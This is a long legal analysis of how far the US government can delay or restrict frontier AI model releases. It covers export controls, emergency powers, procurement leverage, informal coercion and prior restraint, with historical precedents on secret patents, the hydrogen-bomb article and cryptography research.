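Suppose a Brazilian engineer lives in Columbus, Ohio, on a work visa. She pastes code into Fable 5 and asks whether the code has a security flaw. Her prompt goes to a server in Virginia, the model writes a reply, and she reads it on her screen.

The engineer is a foreign person under the rules because she is on a visa. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* explains that the restriction does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or "protected individuals", a group that includes refugees.

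Nothing has left the country, so Commerce would have to rely on the deemed-export rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines a deemed export as releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The rule treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, which here is Brazil.

The answer therefore depends on whether Anthropic has released anything. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares these with a foreign person in speech or writing. The engineer has not seen Fable's weights, design or source code. She has read a few paragraphs about her own program, which tell her almost nothing about how to build or run the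 model. On an ordinary reading, Anthropic has not released the model to her and needs no licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the opposite reading "a considerable stretch".

The result would change if Anthropic hired the engineer and let her work with the weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks export law applies most clearly to weights because they are the technology itself (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). But a control on weights would mainly exclude Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers who would have to fix the weakness that worried officials. It would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

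If the engineer sent the same prompt from São Paulo, Commerce would not need the deemed-export rule, because the reply would actually leave the United States. But the model would still be in Virginia, so Commerce would have to show that the regulations control the reply itself.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought Lutnick's letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. If it did not, Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving foreign customers. But relying on that reading to serve millions of users would have been risky, because a wilful violation of the Act can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

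### Could copying make access an export?

Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to base its argument on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. A competitor can gain much of a model's ability this way without seeing its weights. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers were doing this to its models, so Commerce could quote the company's own statements.

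Commerce would have difficulty arguing that letting a customer prompt a model releases the model's technology. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, states that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal anything. A single prompt creates at most a remote possibility of copying the model. Commerce could answer that distillation does happen, but then the release would occur when someone extracted the model's abilities, and most customers never try to.

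Under the 2016 rule, BIS also treats a person who uses a password to take technology from a database as the cause of the release, rather than whoever put the technology there. By analogy, the company doing the distilling would need the licence. The analogy is imperfect because a database holds finished documents, while Anthropic's servers generate each answer for a paying customer.

The treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which the machine runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though specialists can, with much effort, reconstruct something like the source code from it. Harvard Law Review reasons that if the possibility of such laborious extraction doesn't create a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't either.

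Commerce might try to use a limit on the exclusion. BIS clarified in the Federal Register (2023) that object code does count under a separate rule on handing over "access information", such as passwords and decryption keys. A customer's API key somewhat resembles a password, but it only lets the customer send prompts and doesn't unlock a copy of the model.

Commerce's biggest obstacle may be its own past treatment of cloud computing. Mayer Brown points to BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have widely relied on. Under those opinions, remote use of software is not an export as long as the provider transfers no technology or source code. The 2016 rule adds that the regulations do not control services "as such", with a few narrow exceptions. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought Commerce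 lacked the power. But a bill that only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what existing law means, and Commerce could argue that the bill merely clarifies that law.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could use the exception for published software, but this defence looks weaker. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts software that a company has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Anyone could subscribe to Fable 5, but subscribers could not download it and pass it on.

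The exception for published technology and software fits open models much better. After BIS proposed to reword it in 2015, someone objected that a company could escape the rules by publishing controlled technology. BIS replied in its 2016 rule that published technology and software are outside the rules. A developer could therefore take a model outside this law by publishing its weights, the one kind of release that nobody can undo. Commerce has kept some encryption software and computer files used to make guns under the rules even when they are published, and it could presumably do the same for weights.

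### Treating the answers as exports

Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could control a model's answers instead of the model. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable generated instructions for a foreign user to build a controlled hacking tool, those instructions might count as technology. Anthropic would have released them, since the user could read them on the screen.

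This theory has some experimental support. The Law Reform Institute used plain questions, without jailbreaks, to ask models from four leading American developers for information about weapons and other military equipment. Its Just Security article, *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, reports that every model produced information that would probably need an export licence in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct. They also tested against the State Department's stricter rules for weapons, so the result does not show that Fable's answers about software would count as controlled technology.

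The institute argues that the developer is the exporter in such cases, because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards to put on it. The developer could still be liable if a user tricked the model, since civil liability for export violations doesn't depend on fault. The institute also argues that the exception for published information often wouldn't apply, because a private reply to one person isn't a publication.

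But the theory does not fit the June letter very well. Lutnick restricted two whole models and did not say which controlled items the models' answers would help anyone build. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has asked for yet are only potential technology, which is the same problem Commerce faces with distillation. The EAR are also narrower than the Act, which covers information "necessary" for a controlled item. The regulations cover only information "required" for the item, meaning information peculiarly responsible for its controlled features. General help with programming would rarely qualify. Since 2022 the rules on hacking technology have also exempted exchanges made to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack, an exemption that could cover much of what the engineer in Ohio wanted.

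On this theory, Commerce could require a licence for particular kinds of answer and leave the developer to block them. Rozenshtein writes that Commerce could justify stopping all foreign use only by showing that Anthropic's filters were not good enough. The company and the government disagreed on that point in June.

Commerce has other ways to act that would be easier to defend. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the main list. BIS did this in January 2020 for certain AI software that analyses satellite images. Every developer could learn from a published entry which abilities concerned officials, though Commerce would still have to explain why remote use was an export.

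The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) added licence requirements for Americans' own activities in connection with foreign military intelligence, whether or not they involve a release. If Anthropic knowingly gave a Chinese military intelligence unit an account, officials could object to the service itself. This would be a sound basis for barring a known or suspected spy, but a poor one for barring ordinary users, such as an engineer in Ohio.

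### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers services more clearly than export law does. Once the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat, the government can block transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury uses this power for sanctions, including measures against Russia that already cover some cloud-based services. The Treasury could forbid American developers from serving a named Chinese company without showing that anyone had released a model.

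A ban on all foreign users would be much harder to justify. IEEPA does not let the president restrict trade in "informational materials", a category that includes books, films and news. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June order, argued that Fable's output deserved the same protection.

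The Treasury would probably answer that IEEPA's exemption covers only works that already exist when the transaction takes place, which is how it has long read the law. A chatbot's reply doesn't exist until somebody asks for it, so on that reading the exemption wouldn't cover it. But this timing weakens the government's case under the export rules, because a reply that doesn't exist yet gives a foreigner only potential access to technology.

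Harvard Law Review also considers Executive Order 13873, which Trump issued under IEEPA in 2019 to protect American communications networks from foreign adversaries. The order mainly covers technology coming into the country. Officials could use it against a Chinese model that American companies want to install, but it is a poor basis for restricting an American model sold abroad.

### Making a company supply, or refusing to buy

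The Defense Production Act of 1950 can apply to a sale between two Americans. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic on 24 February, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He warned that if Anthropic kept its limits on military use, the Pentagon might declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without those limits.

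Congress wrote the Act mainly to make companies supply things. The president can require a company to fill defence orders before its other orders and can allocate materials and services for national defence. That power could still slow a release. In April, one of the White House's reasons for opposing wider access to Mythos was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve the government and everyone else. Officials could have used a priority order to put government work first, and other customers might have had to wait.

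That would be a side effect of a shortage, however, and would not give officials a general power to keep a model off the market. Under the Act, they can control how a material reaches civilian buyers only if it is scarce and essential to defence, and the government could not otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. A worry that hackers might misuse a model has nothing to do with scarcity. In 2023 President Biden used a different part of the Act to order developers to report their safety tests, but Trump later revoked the order. Mandatory reports would give officials more information before a launch, but would not give them the power to postpone it.

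The government can also use its position as a customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. A buyer that large could ask for 30 days with every new model as a contract term. A developer that signed would be bound by that term, but it could instead refuse, lose the sale, and still release its model to everyone else.

Judge Lin drew a similar line in August when she ruled on the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. She accepted that the department was free to choose its AI suppliers, but said national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She found that Hegseth had exceeded his legal authority when he told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

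She also examined the evidence closely. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo that officials wrote after taking two of the three measures she reviewed. They eventually conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. A month later, the appeals court in Washington was more deferential and upheld the separate designation under another law, so it remains unclear how far the government can use this kind of leverage.

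### What a court can review

A court would have much less room to examine an export order. Judge Lin relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from that law. A judge therefore could not set aside the June letter merely because its reasons were thin or officials had ignored the evidence.

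A company can still argue that an export order violates the Constitution or that the agency lacked the power to issue it. The Supreme Court made the second argument very hard to win in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), which held that a challenger must normally show that the agency acted entirely outside its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. Even Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, rejected its argument that the administration had violated the separation of powers.

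The strongest criticism of the June letter may therefore not be the most useful in court. Whether a chat session counts as a release depends largely on what BIS's own regulations mean. A judge might think Commerce misread them but still not find that it violated a specific prohibition.

Under Section 4817, Commerce "may not control" any technology covered by IEEPA's exceptions, which include informational materials. Harvard Law Review describes that exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack, but Congress wrote it into this part of the export statute. A challenger who persuaded a judge that Fable was informational material could cite this clear prohibition. Commerce could then fall back on the military-intelligence rule, but would have more trouble defending a worldwide ban with that rule alone.

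Timing can also prevent a ruling. Legion sued on 23 June, eleven days after the order, and Commerce withdrew the restrictions a week later. Legion dropped the case once foreign users could reach the models again (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). If the case had continued, the government might have argued that there was nothing left to decide. It made that argument in a case about computer files for 3-D printed guns after the State Department stopped regulating the files (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023)).

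Courts sometimes keep a case alive when an agency could easily return to the disputed conduct. Legion would have had some evidence that Commerce could do so, since Lutnick had reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, objects in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the withdrawal letter contained no criteria for doing so and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. The withdrawal still referred to a "deemed export" of the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), so Commerce had not abandoned its theory.

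### Could the government stop a release to Americans?

A hypothetical developer admits only customers it has verified as Americans or permanent residents, runs its model on servers in the United States, and has no foreign nationals working on it. This case is artificial, but it shows which powers depend on a foreign link.

| Power | Could it stop this release? |
|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | No, because nobody exports anything or releases it to a foreign person |
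| IEEPA | No, unless a foreigner has an interest in the transaction |
| Executive Order 13873 | No for an American model; possibly for one from a foreign adversary |
| Defense Production Act | Not directly, but it could put government orders ahead of other customers |
| Procurement | No, but the developer could lose government business |

None of these laws clearly lets officials stop an American company from selling an American model to Americans because the model might be dangerous. To delay such a release, officials need the developer's agreement. They can seek it by offering contracts or threatening to withhold them, within limits that depend partly on the First Amendment.

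But few developers could meet the conditions of this example. An American bank that uses the model probably employs some people on work visas, and each of them is a foreign person under the export rules. Commerce's exemption letting Mythos 5 return to selected American institutions mattered legally because it covered their foreign employees; their American staff had never needed a licence. A developer that could check every user's nationality would have had less to fear from the June order, since it could have kept selling to Americans while it argued with Commerce about everyone else.

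## When does a request become unlawful pressure?

Officials who lack the power to delay a release can still try to persuade a developer to delay it. The First Amendment lets them argue forcefully, but it bars them from using threats to make a private company suppress speech, even if the company could lawfully refuse. Lawyers call such threats informal coercion, or jawboning. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) draws the line between trying to "convince" and trying to "coerce". To challenge the GPT-5.6 request successfully, somebody with a right to sue would have to show that officials coerced the developer and that releasing a model counts as speech.

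### Paperbacks, insurers and social media

In 1956 Rhode Island created a commission to protect young people from corrupting books. It could not ban anything, but it sent notices to Max Silverstein & Sons, the wholesaler for most of the state, naming titles it considered "objectionable", including the bestselling novel *Peyton Place* and issues of *Playboy*. In the notices, the commission asked for Silverstein's cooperation or thanked him for it in advance, and usually reminded him that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what he had done. Silverstein, who received at least 35 notices, refused orders for the listed titles and collected unsold copies from shops.

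Four publishers sued and won at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island argued that Silverstein, the distributor, had been free to ignore the notices, and the justices agreed that ignoring them would not have been illegal. But they found that he had not complied voluntarily, because people do not lightly disregard thinly veiled threats of prosecution. The justices still allowed police to consult a distributor privately if they genuinely meant to help him obey a valid law.

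The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. Her department had found violations in insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Vullo met executives of Lloyd's of London. According to the NRA, she told them she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed.

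An appeals court had treated the meeting as ordinary law enforcement, but all nine Supreme Court justices disagreed. Taking the NRA's allegations as true, as courts do at that early stage, they held that officials violate the First Amendment if their conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. Vullo's alleged conduct could violate the First Amendment even though the insurance was illegal and she had gone after business deals rather than the NRA's statements. In July 2025, the appeals court rejected the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make her personally liable.

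Four weeks after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court's decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) showed how hard it can be to get such a case heard. Two states and five social media users claimed that the White House, the FBI and other agencies had pressed platforms such as Facebook to remove posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. The Court ruled 6–3 that none of them could sue, so it never decided whether officials had coerced anyone. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, they had to show that a particular official was likely to make a platform suppress their posts again soon. They could not, partly because the platforms had often enforced their own rules without prompting. The Court also refused to let users sue merely because they wanted to read what other people had posted.

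The NRA did not have this problem. The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech* pointed out before the *Murthy* ruling that the group's former insurers were still refusing to do business with it.

### Was OpenAI free to refuse?

In *Vullo*, the U.S. Supreme Court endorsed four factors that appeals courts use to tell persuasion from coercion, though only as a guide. No single factor decides a case. The evidence on GPT-5.6 is mixed on each factor.

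| Factor | Evidence of coercion | Evidence of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| The official's power over the company | Lutnick, who told Altman to wait, had restricted Anthropic's models 12 days earlier | The two White House offices that made the request cannot fine or prosecute a developer |
| Wording and tone | Altman told staff that the government would approve customers one by one | No public account quotes a threat, and a White House official later said companies need no permission |
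| How the company understood the request | OpenAI disliked the arrangement but waited for what it took to be a green light | OpenAI said the model's jump in ability justified a phased release |
| Any mention of consequences | Anthropic's two newest models were offline when the request came | Nobody has reported that officials told OpenAI what would happen if it refused |

A plaintiff's best argument is the timing, because a threat can be implicit and OpenAI's executives already knew what had just happened to Anthropic. Many lawyers doubted that Lutnick had the power to issue his June order, but those doubts would not help the government much, since the Rhode Island commission's pressure was unlawful even though it could not punish anybody itself. Altman agreed because he wanted the quickest route to a general release, much as Silverstein, the wholesaler, complied to stay out of court.

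The government could answer that OpenAI is in a much stronger position than a book wholesaler. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter in *Bantam Books*, thought a sophisticated business with competent lawyers could ignore the commission and defend itself if prosecutors acted. Officials might also claim they were only helping OpenAI stay within export law, as in the private consultations that the justices allowed in that 1963 case. But they would then in effect be admitting that OpenAI had reason to fear an order.

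A bigger obstacle for the plaintiff is the purpose of the request. Rhode Island objected to the content of the books, and Vullo allegedly wanted to weaken a group whose views she opposed. Officials asked OpenAI to wait because they thought GPT-5.6 was too good at hacking, and nobody has suggested that they disliked any opinion it expressed. Anthropic had a stronger claim when it sued in March over the Pentagon's supply chain designations. Its complaint accused officials of retaliating against the company "for adhering to its protected viewpoint" on AI safety (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). At a hearing, a California judge seemed unconvinced that the Pentagon had acted on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label*.

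On the known facts, a court would probably not find that officials coerced OpenAI in June. A developer that receives a later request may have better evidence, because it could quote Kessler's July remark to Congress about his bureau's "tools" to show that the request carried a threat.

### Stopping speech in advance

A prior restraint is a ban on speech before it is published. American courts distrust such bans even more than punishment afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the state had used a nuisance law to shut down the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis newspaper that accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck down the ban 5–4, but suggested that the government could stop a newspaper from printing troopship sailing dates in wartime.

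Forty years later, the Nixon administration sued to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The *Times* had to stop publishing them for 15 days, about as long as the public waited for GPT-5.6. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Court ruled 6–3 that the government had not met its heavy burden. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Only one other justice joined his opinion, but lawyers often treat those words as the test.

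Officials could hardly have met that test for GPT-5.6. In OpenAI's trials, the model never completed a working attack on well-defended software, and it became publicly available 13 days later anyway. A federal judge did find that the government had met the test in 1979, when he stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works.

Courts are more tolerant of some systems of advance review. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a state could require cinemas to submit films to a censorship board if the procedure protected them from abuse. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to treat a licensing rule for AI models in a similar way. Both work for organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and they consider such a rule sound policy. They list four safeguards it would need:

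- clear standards for approving or refusing a release;
- a prompt decision;
- review by a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

OpenAI got a fairly prompt decision, 11 days after the preview opened, but officials had no deadline and the other three safeguards were missing. In *Bantam Books*, the justices criticised Rhode Island on much the same grounds, because its commission suppressed books without the protections of a criminal trial. By calling its review voluntary, the administration avoids having to ask Congress for a licensing law. But if a court found the review compulsory in practice, the missing safeguards would count heavily against the administration.

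### Which parts of a model are speech?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether releasing a model is speech. The answer probably differs for a model's source code, its weights, its outputs and access to it as a service.

Two appeals courts treated source code as speech in disputes over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle without an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, finding that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one, so it is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said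 courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest in restricting it. Both rulings would help a developer that wanted to publish its training methods, but they would do little for OpenAI, which kept its code private and sold access to the finished model.

Weights are harder to describe as speech. A large model can have trillions of them, and nobody reads them to learn what another person thinks. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, since both instruct a machine, and conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect them. The Ninth Circuit panel had not decided whether object code is protected. A developer of open models could reply that researchers publish weights so that others can study them, much as cryptographers published code.

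A model's answers look most like speech. Mark and Scher argue that people who use a model to express themselves keep their First Amendment rights. Readers have rights too, and in 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail. But Mark and Scher doubt that a court would give speech rights to the model itself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

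Some output works more like a command than a statement. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), an appeals court declined to protect trading software whose sellers told customers to follow its signals mechanically. A court could take the same view of a model that writes an exploit and runs it, though a written explanation of the same flaw is much closer to a textbook.

The GPT-5.6 request delayed access to a service. Preston Byrne, a lawyer whom the blogger thezvi quotes, argues that people both speak and listen when they use a language model, so the government regulates expression when it controls that use. On that view, officials kept a new kind of printing press from the public. The blogger answers that the government already regulates many things that are as much speech as a model is. He also predicts that if courts barred all control over how people use models, the government would try to stop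 companies from training the most advanced ones.

The closest Supreme Court decision on access is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required the Chinese owner of TikTok, a video service with about 170 million American users, to sell it or leave the American market. The justices assumed that the law affected speech but upheld it unanimously. They accepted that Congress wanted to stop China from collecting users' data, an aim unrelated to the videos' content. The government therefore had to meet a fairly lenient test, showing that it had an important interest and that the restriction was not much broader than that interest required.

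Officials could make a similar argument about hacking, and the security of computer networks is clearly an important interest. But the restriction on GPT-5.6 was broader than that interest required, because the preview also held back Luna, which was worse at hacking than a model OpenAI already sold. The justices in the TikTok case also deferred to Congress, which had passed a law, whereas only a few officials had decided that GPT-5.6 should wait.

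The government would face a stricter test if a court thought officials were targeting particular content, such as instructions for an attack. Mark and Scher believe the government could sometimes pass it. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to prove that either of the two groups in the case was about to attack the United States.

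### The customer that sued

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued over the June order against Anthropic, not the request to OpenAI. Some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada, so they would have lost Fable 5 even if Anthropic could have kept serving Americans. Legion filed its complaint in Washington on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not regain the competitive ground it was losing, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

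Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. It argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. It asked the court to set the order aside and to suspend it during the case. Legion's argument that Fable's answers were informational materials came closest to a free-speech claim, since Harvard Law Review traces the exemption for such materials to First Amendment values.

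Legion could show standing more easily than the social media users in *Murthy* because it could point to a written order that named the product and excluded some of Legion's staff. Anthropic could not lawfully have served those employees without a licence, so the government would have struggled to blame Anthropic for cutting them off.

Legion dropped its suit after Commerce lifted the order, before any judge ruled on those claims. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers at Spencer Fane, said the case had been about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning". The next customer that wants a ruling on that question will have to file a new suit.

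No lawsuit over the GPT-5.6 request has become public. Anthropic's suits concern the Pentagon. Dozens of scientists and researchers from OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, backed Anthropic in a joint letter to the court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*.

### Why a developer may prefer not to sue

OpenAI was the obvious company to challenge the GPT-5.6 request, because it knew what officials had said and stood to lose sales. But a lawsuit would have taken far longer than the delay. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designations in March, and Judge Lin did not strike one down until August. The NRA waited six years for its Supreme Court ruling.

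OpenAI would also have gained little by suing. The NRA could seek damages because Vullo worked for a state. Since *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), a plaintiff generally cannot collect damages from federal officials for retaliating against speech. OpenAI could only have asked a court to declare the request unlawful or forbid similar pressure in future. Meanwhile, it would have had to keep dealing with the government as a customer, export regulator and reviewer of its next model.

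Anthropic seems to have made the same calculation in June, although it was already suing the Pentagon and had lost both of its newest models. It negotiated and did not join Legion's case. When The Next Web asked for comment, it cited an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Commerce lifted the order after 18 days. Anthropic had more reason to sue the Pentagon, because its talks with the department had already failed and the designations could have shut it out of military work for years.

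In 1963, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that a distributor who cannot sell a few titles is unlikely to lose enough money to go to court, so publishers must be able to sue for themselves. An AI model usually has no separate publisher that could sue. The developer, which has the most money at stake in a release, also has the most to lose by angering officials.

If developers don't sue, their customers could try. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, has asked who outside the AI companies would have standing to bring First Amendment suits over frontier models. A business that wanted GPT-5.6 in June would have struggled to prove that officials caused its wait, since OpenAI might have needed some of that time anyway, and the business could buy the model by 9 July. Courts sometimes hear disputes that end before a normal lawsuit could finish, but the plaintiff must show that the same thing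 is likely to happen to it again. An organisation that OpenAI had chosen for the preview and then dropped because officials objected would have a better case, but no such organisation has come forward.

Members of Congress can investigate without showing that the delay harmed them. Committees can question officials under oath and demand their messages with OpenAI. Congress could also require officials to make every request in writing and give reasons. The publishers in *Bantam Books* could show the judges the commission's notices, but no written request to OpenAI has become public.

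For now, much of the evidence comes from reporters, who revealed the request before OpenAI announced it. Journalists can also ask the Office of Science and Technology Policy for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the government may withhold confidential business information and internal deliberations.

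## What happened when governments asked for other technology to be held back?

Long before it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the US government tried to hold back patents, a magazine article, encryption programs and research on bird flu. In some cases it relied on a statute, and in others on little more than a letter or a phone call. More than 6,000 inventions are still secret, but the magazine printed its article about eight months after officials objected.

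### Secret patents

An inventor who wants a patent has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to build it, and the Patent Office eventually publishes the description. The government first made exceptions for military inventions, through secrecy orders, during the First World War. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended these orders into peacetime, according to Nestor's *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026).

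Patent Office staff compare applications with a list of sensitive subjects and refer any matches to a defence agency. If the agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must order secrecy. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* limits each order to a year, but the Commissioner must renew it whenever the agency finds that the national interest still requires it. An inventor who discloses the invention risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

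The Patent Office lifts few secrecy orders on inventions. Aftergood, in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, lists 6,471 in effect at the end of September 2024. Over the previous five years, the office had imposed 674 and lifted 81. Private inventors received 76 of the new orders, and most of the rest went to government employees or contractors. For the following year, the patent attorney Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, gives 6,543 orders in effect and 18 new ones on private inventors.

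An inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but may not know what to argue, because the government need not explain what makes the invention dangerous. The list of sensitive subjects is classified. The last version public in readable form dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats. Inventors can also claim compensation from the agency that wanted the order. If the two sides cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair. Inventors can sue for more, but Hansen points out that it is hard to prove the value of something that never reached the market. Nestor notes that a House committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

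The best evidence on whether such secrecy works comes from the Second World War, when the Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, then lifted them in bulk when the war ended. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross finds that the orders apparently kept sensitive technology out of public view. But the affected companies moved their patenting into other fields, a shift that lasted until at least 1960, and other inventors built less on the hidden work. Those orders could last for years, so a two-week delay to an AI model would probably do much less harm of this kind.

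### A magazine and the hydrogen bomb

In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* not to print an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine reluctantly agreed to change the article and burned 3,000 copies it had already printed.

*The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, refused a similar request in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had pieced together from public sources how a hydrogen bomb works. On 27 February the magazine sent his article to the Department of Energy to check the technical details. The department's chief lawyer telephoned the editors on 1 March and asked them not to publish it. The next day another official offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine declined on 7 March, and the government sued the next day. On 9 March federal judge Robert Warren temporarily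 barred the magazine from publishing the secret parts.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) extended the ban on 26 March for as long as the case lasted. He relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which covers information on the design of nuclear weapons even if a private citizen works it out. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb, and he thought the article could help a medium-sized country get one sooner by steering it away from "blind alleys", though he did not think anyone could build a bomb from the article alone. He also reasoned that a court could later correct a mistake that silenced a magazine, unlike one that led to nuclear war. Bethe supported the government this time, saying in a sworn statement that the public literature did not contain the design.

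Two official reports containing the article's three key ideas had sat for several years on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, because the government had declassified them by mistake. In June Warren ruled that this error had not put the ideas in the public domain, and kept the ban in place. Some government physicists complained that officials had given away a secret by suing, because the lawsuit in effect confirmed that Morland's design was right.

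Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then worked out his own design and described it in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The ban had lasted about six months, and no higher court ruled on whether it was lawful.

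### The NSA and the cryptographers

The NSA dominated cryptography, the science of codes, until university researchers began making major advances in the 1970s. The agency worried that they might publish codes it could not break, or alert foreign governments to weaknesses in codes it was already breaking.

Early US attempts to control cryptography research went badly. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at a coming conference might break arms export law. The institute held the conference anyway, though professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them. The NSA denied any part in the letter. In 1978 the Patent Office put a secrecy order on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and lifted it about two months later after protests.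 *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes both episodes. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) adds that, according to an internal Justice Department memo, using the arms export rules to screen such papers before publication was unconstitutional.

The government also had influence because it funded research. In the summer of 1980 the NSA objected to two National Science Foundation grant applications. They came from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who had helped invent one of the most widely used encryption methods. Adleman got his grant that December, on condition that if a result might need to be classified, he would hold it back for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the same clause and negotiated a milder one, and he got his grant in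 September 1981.

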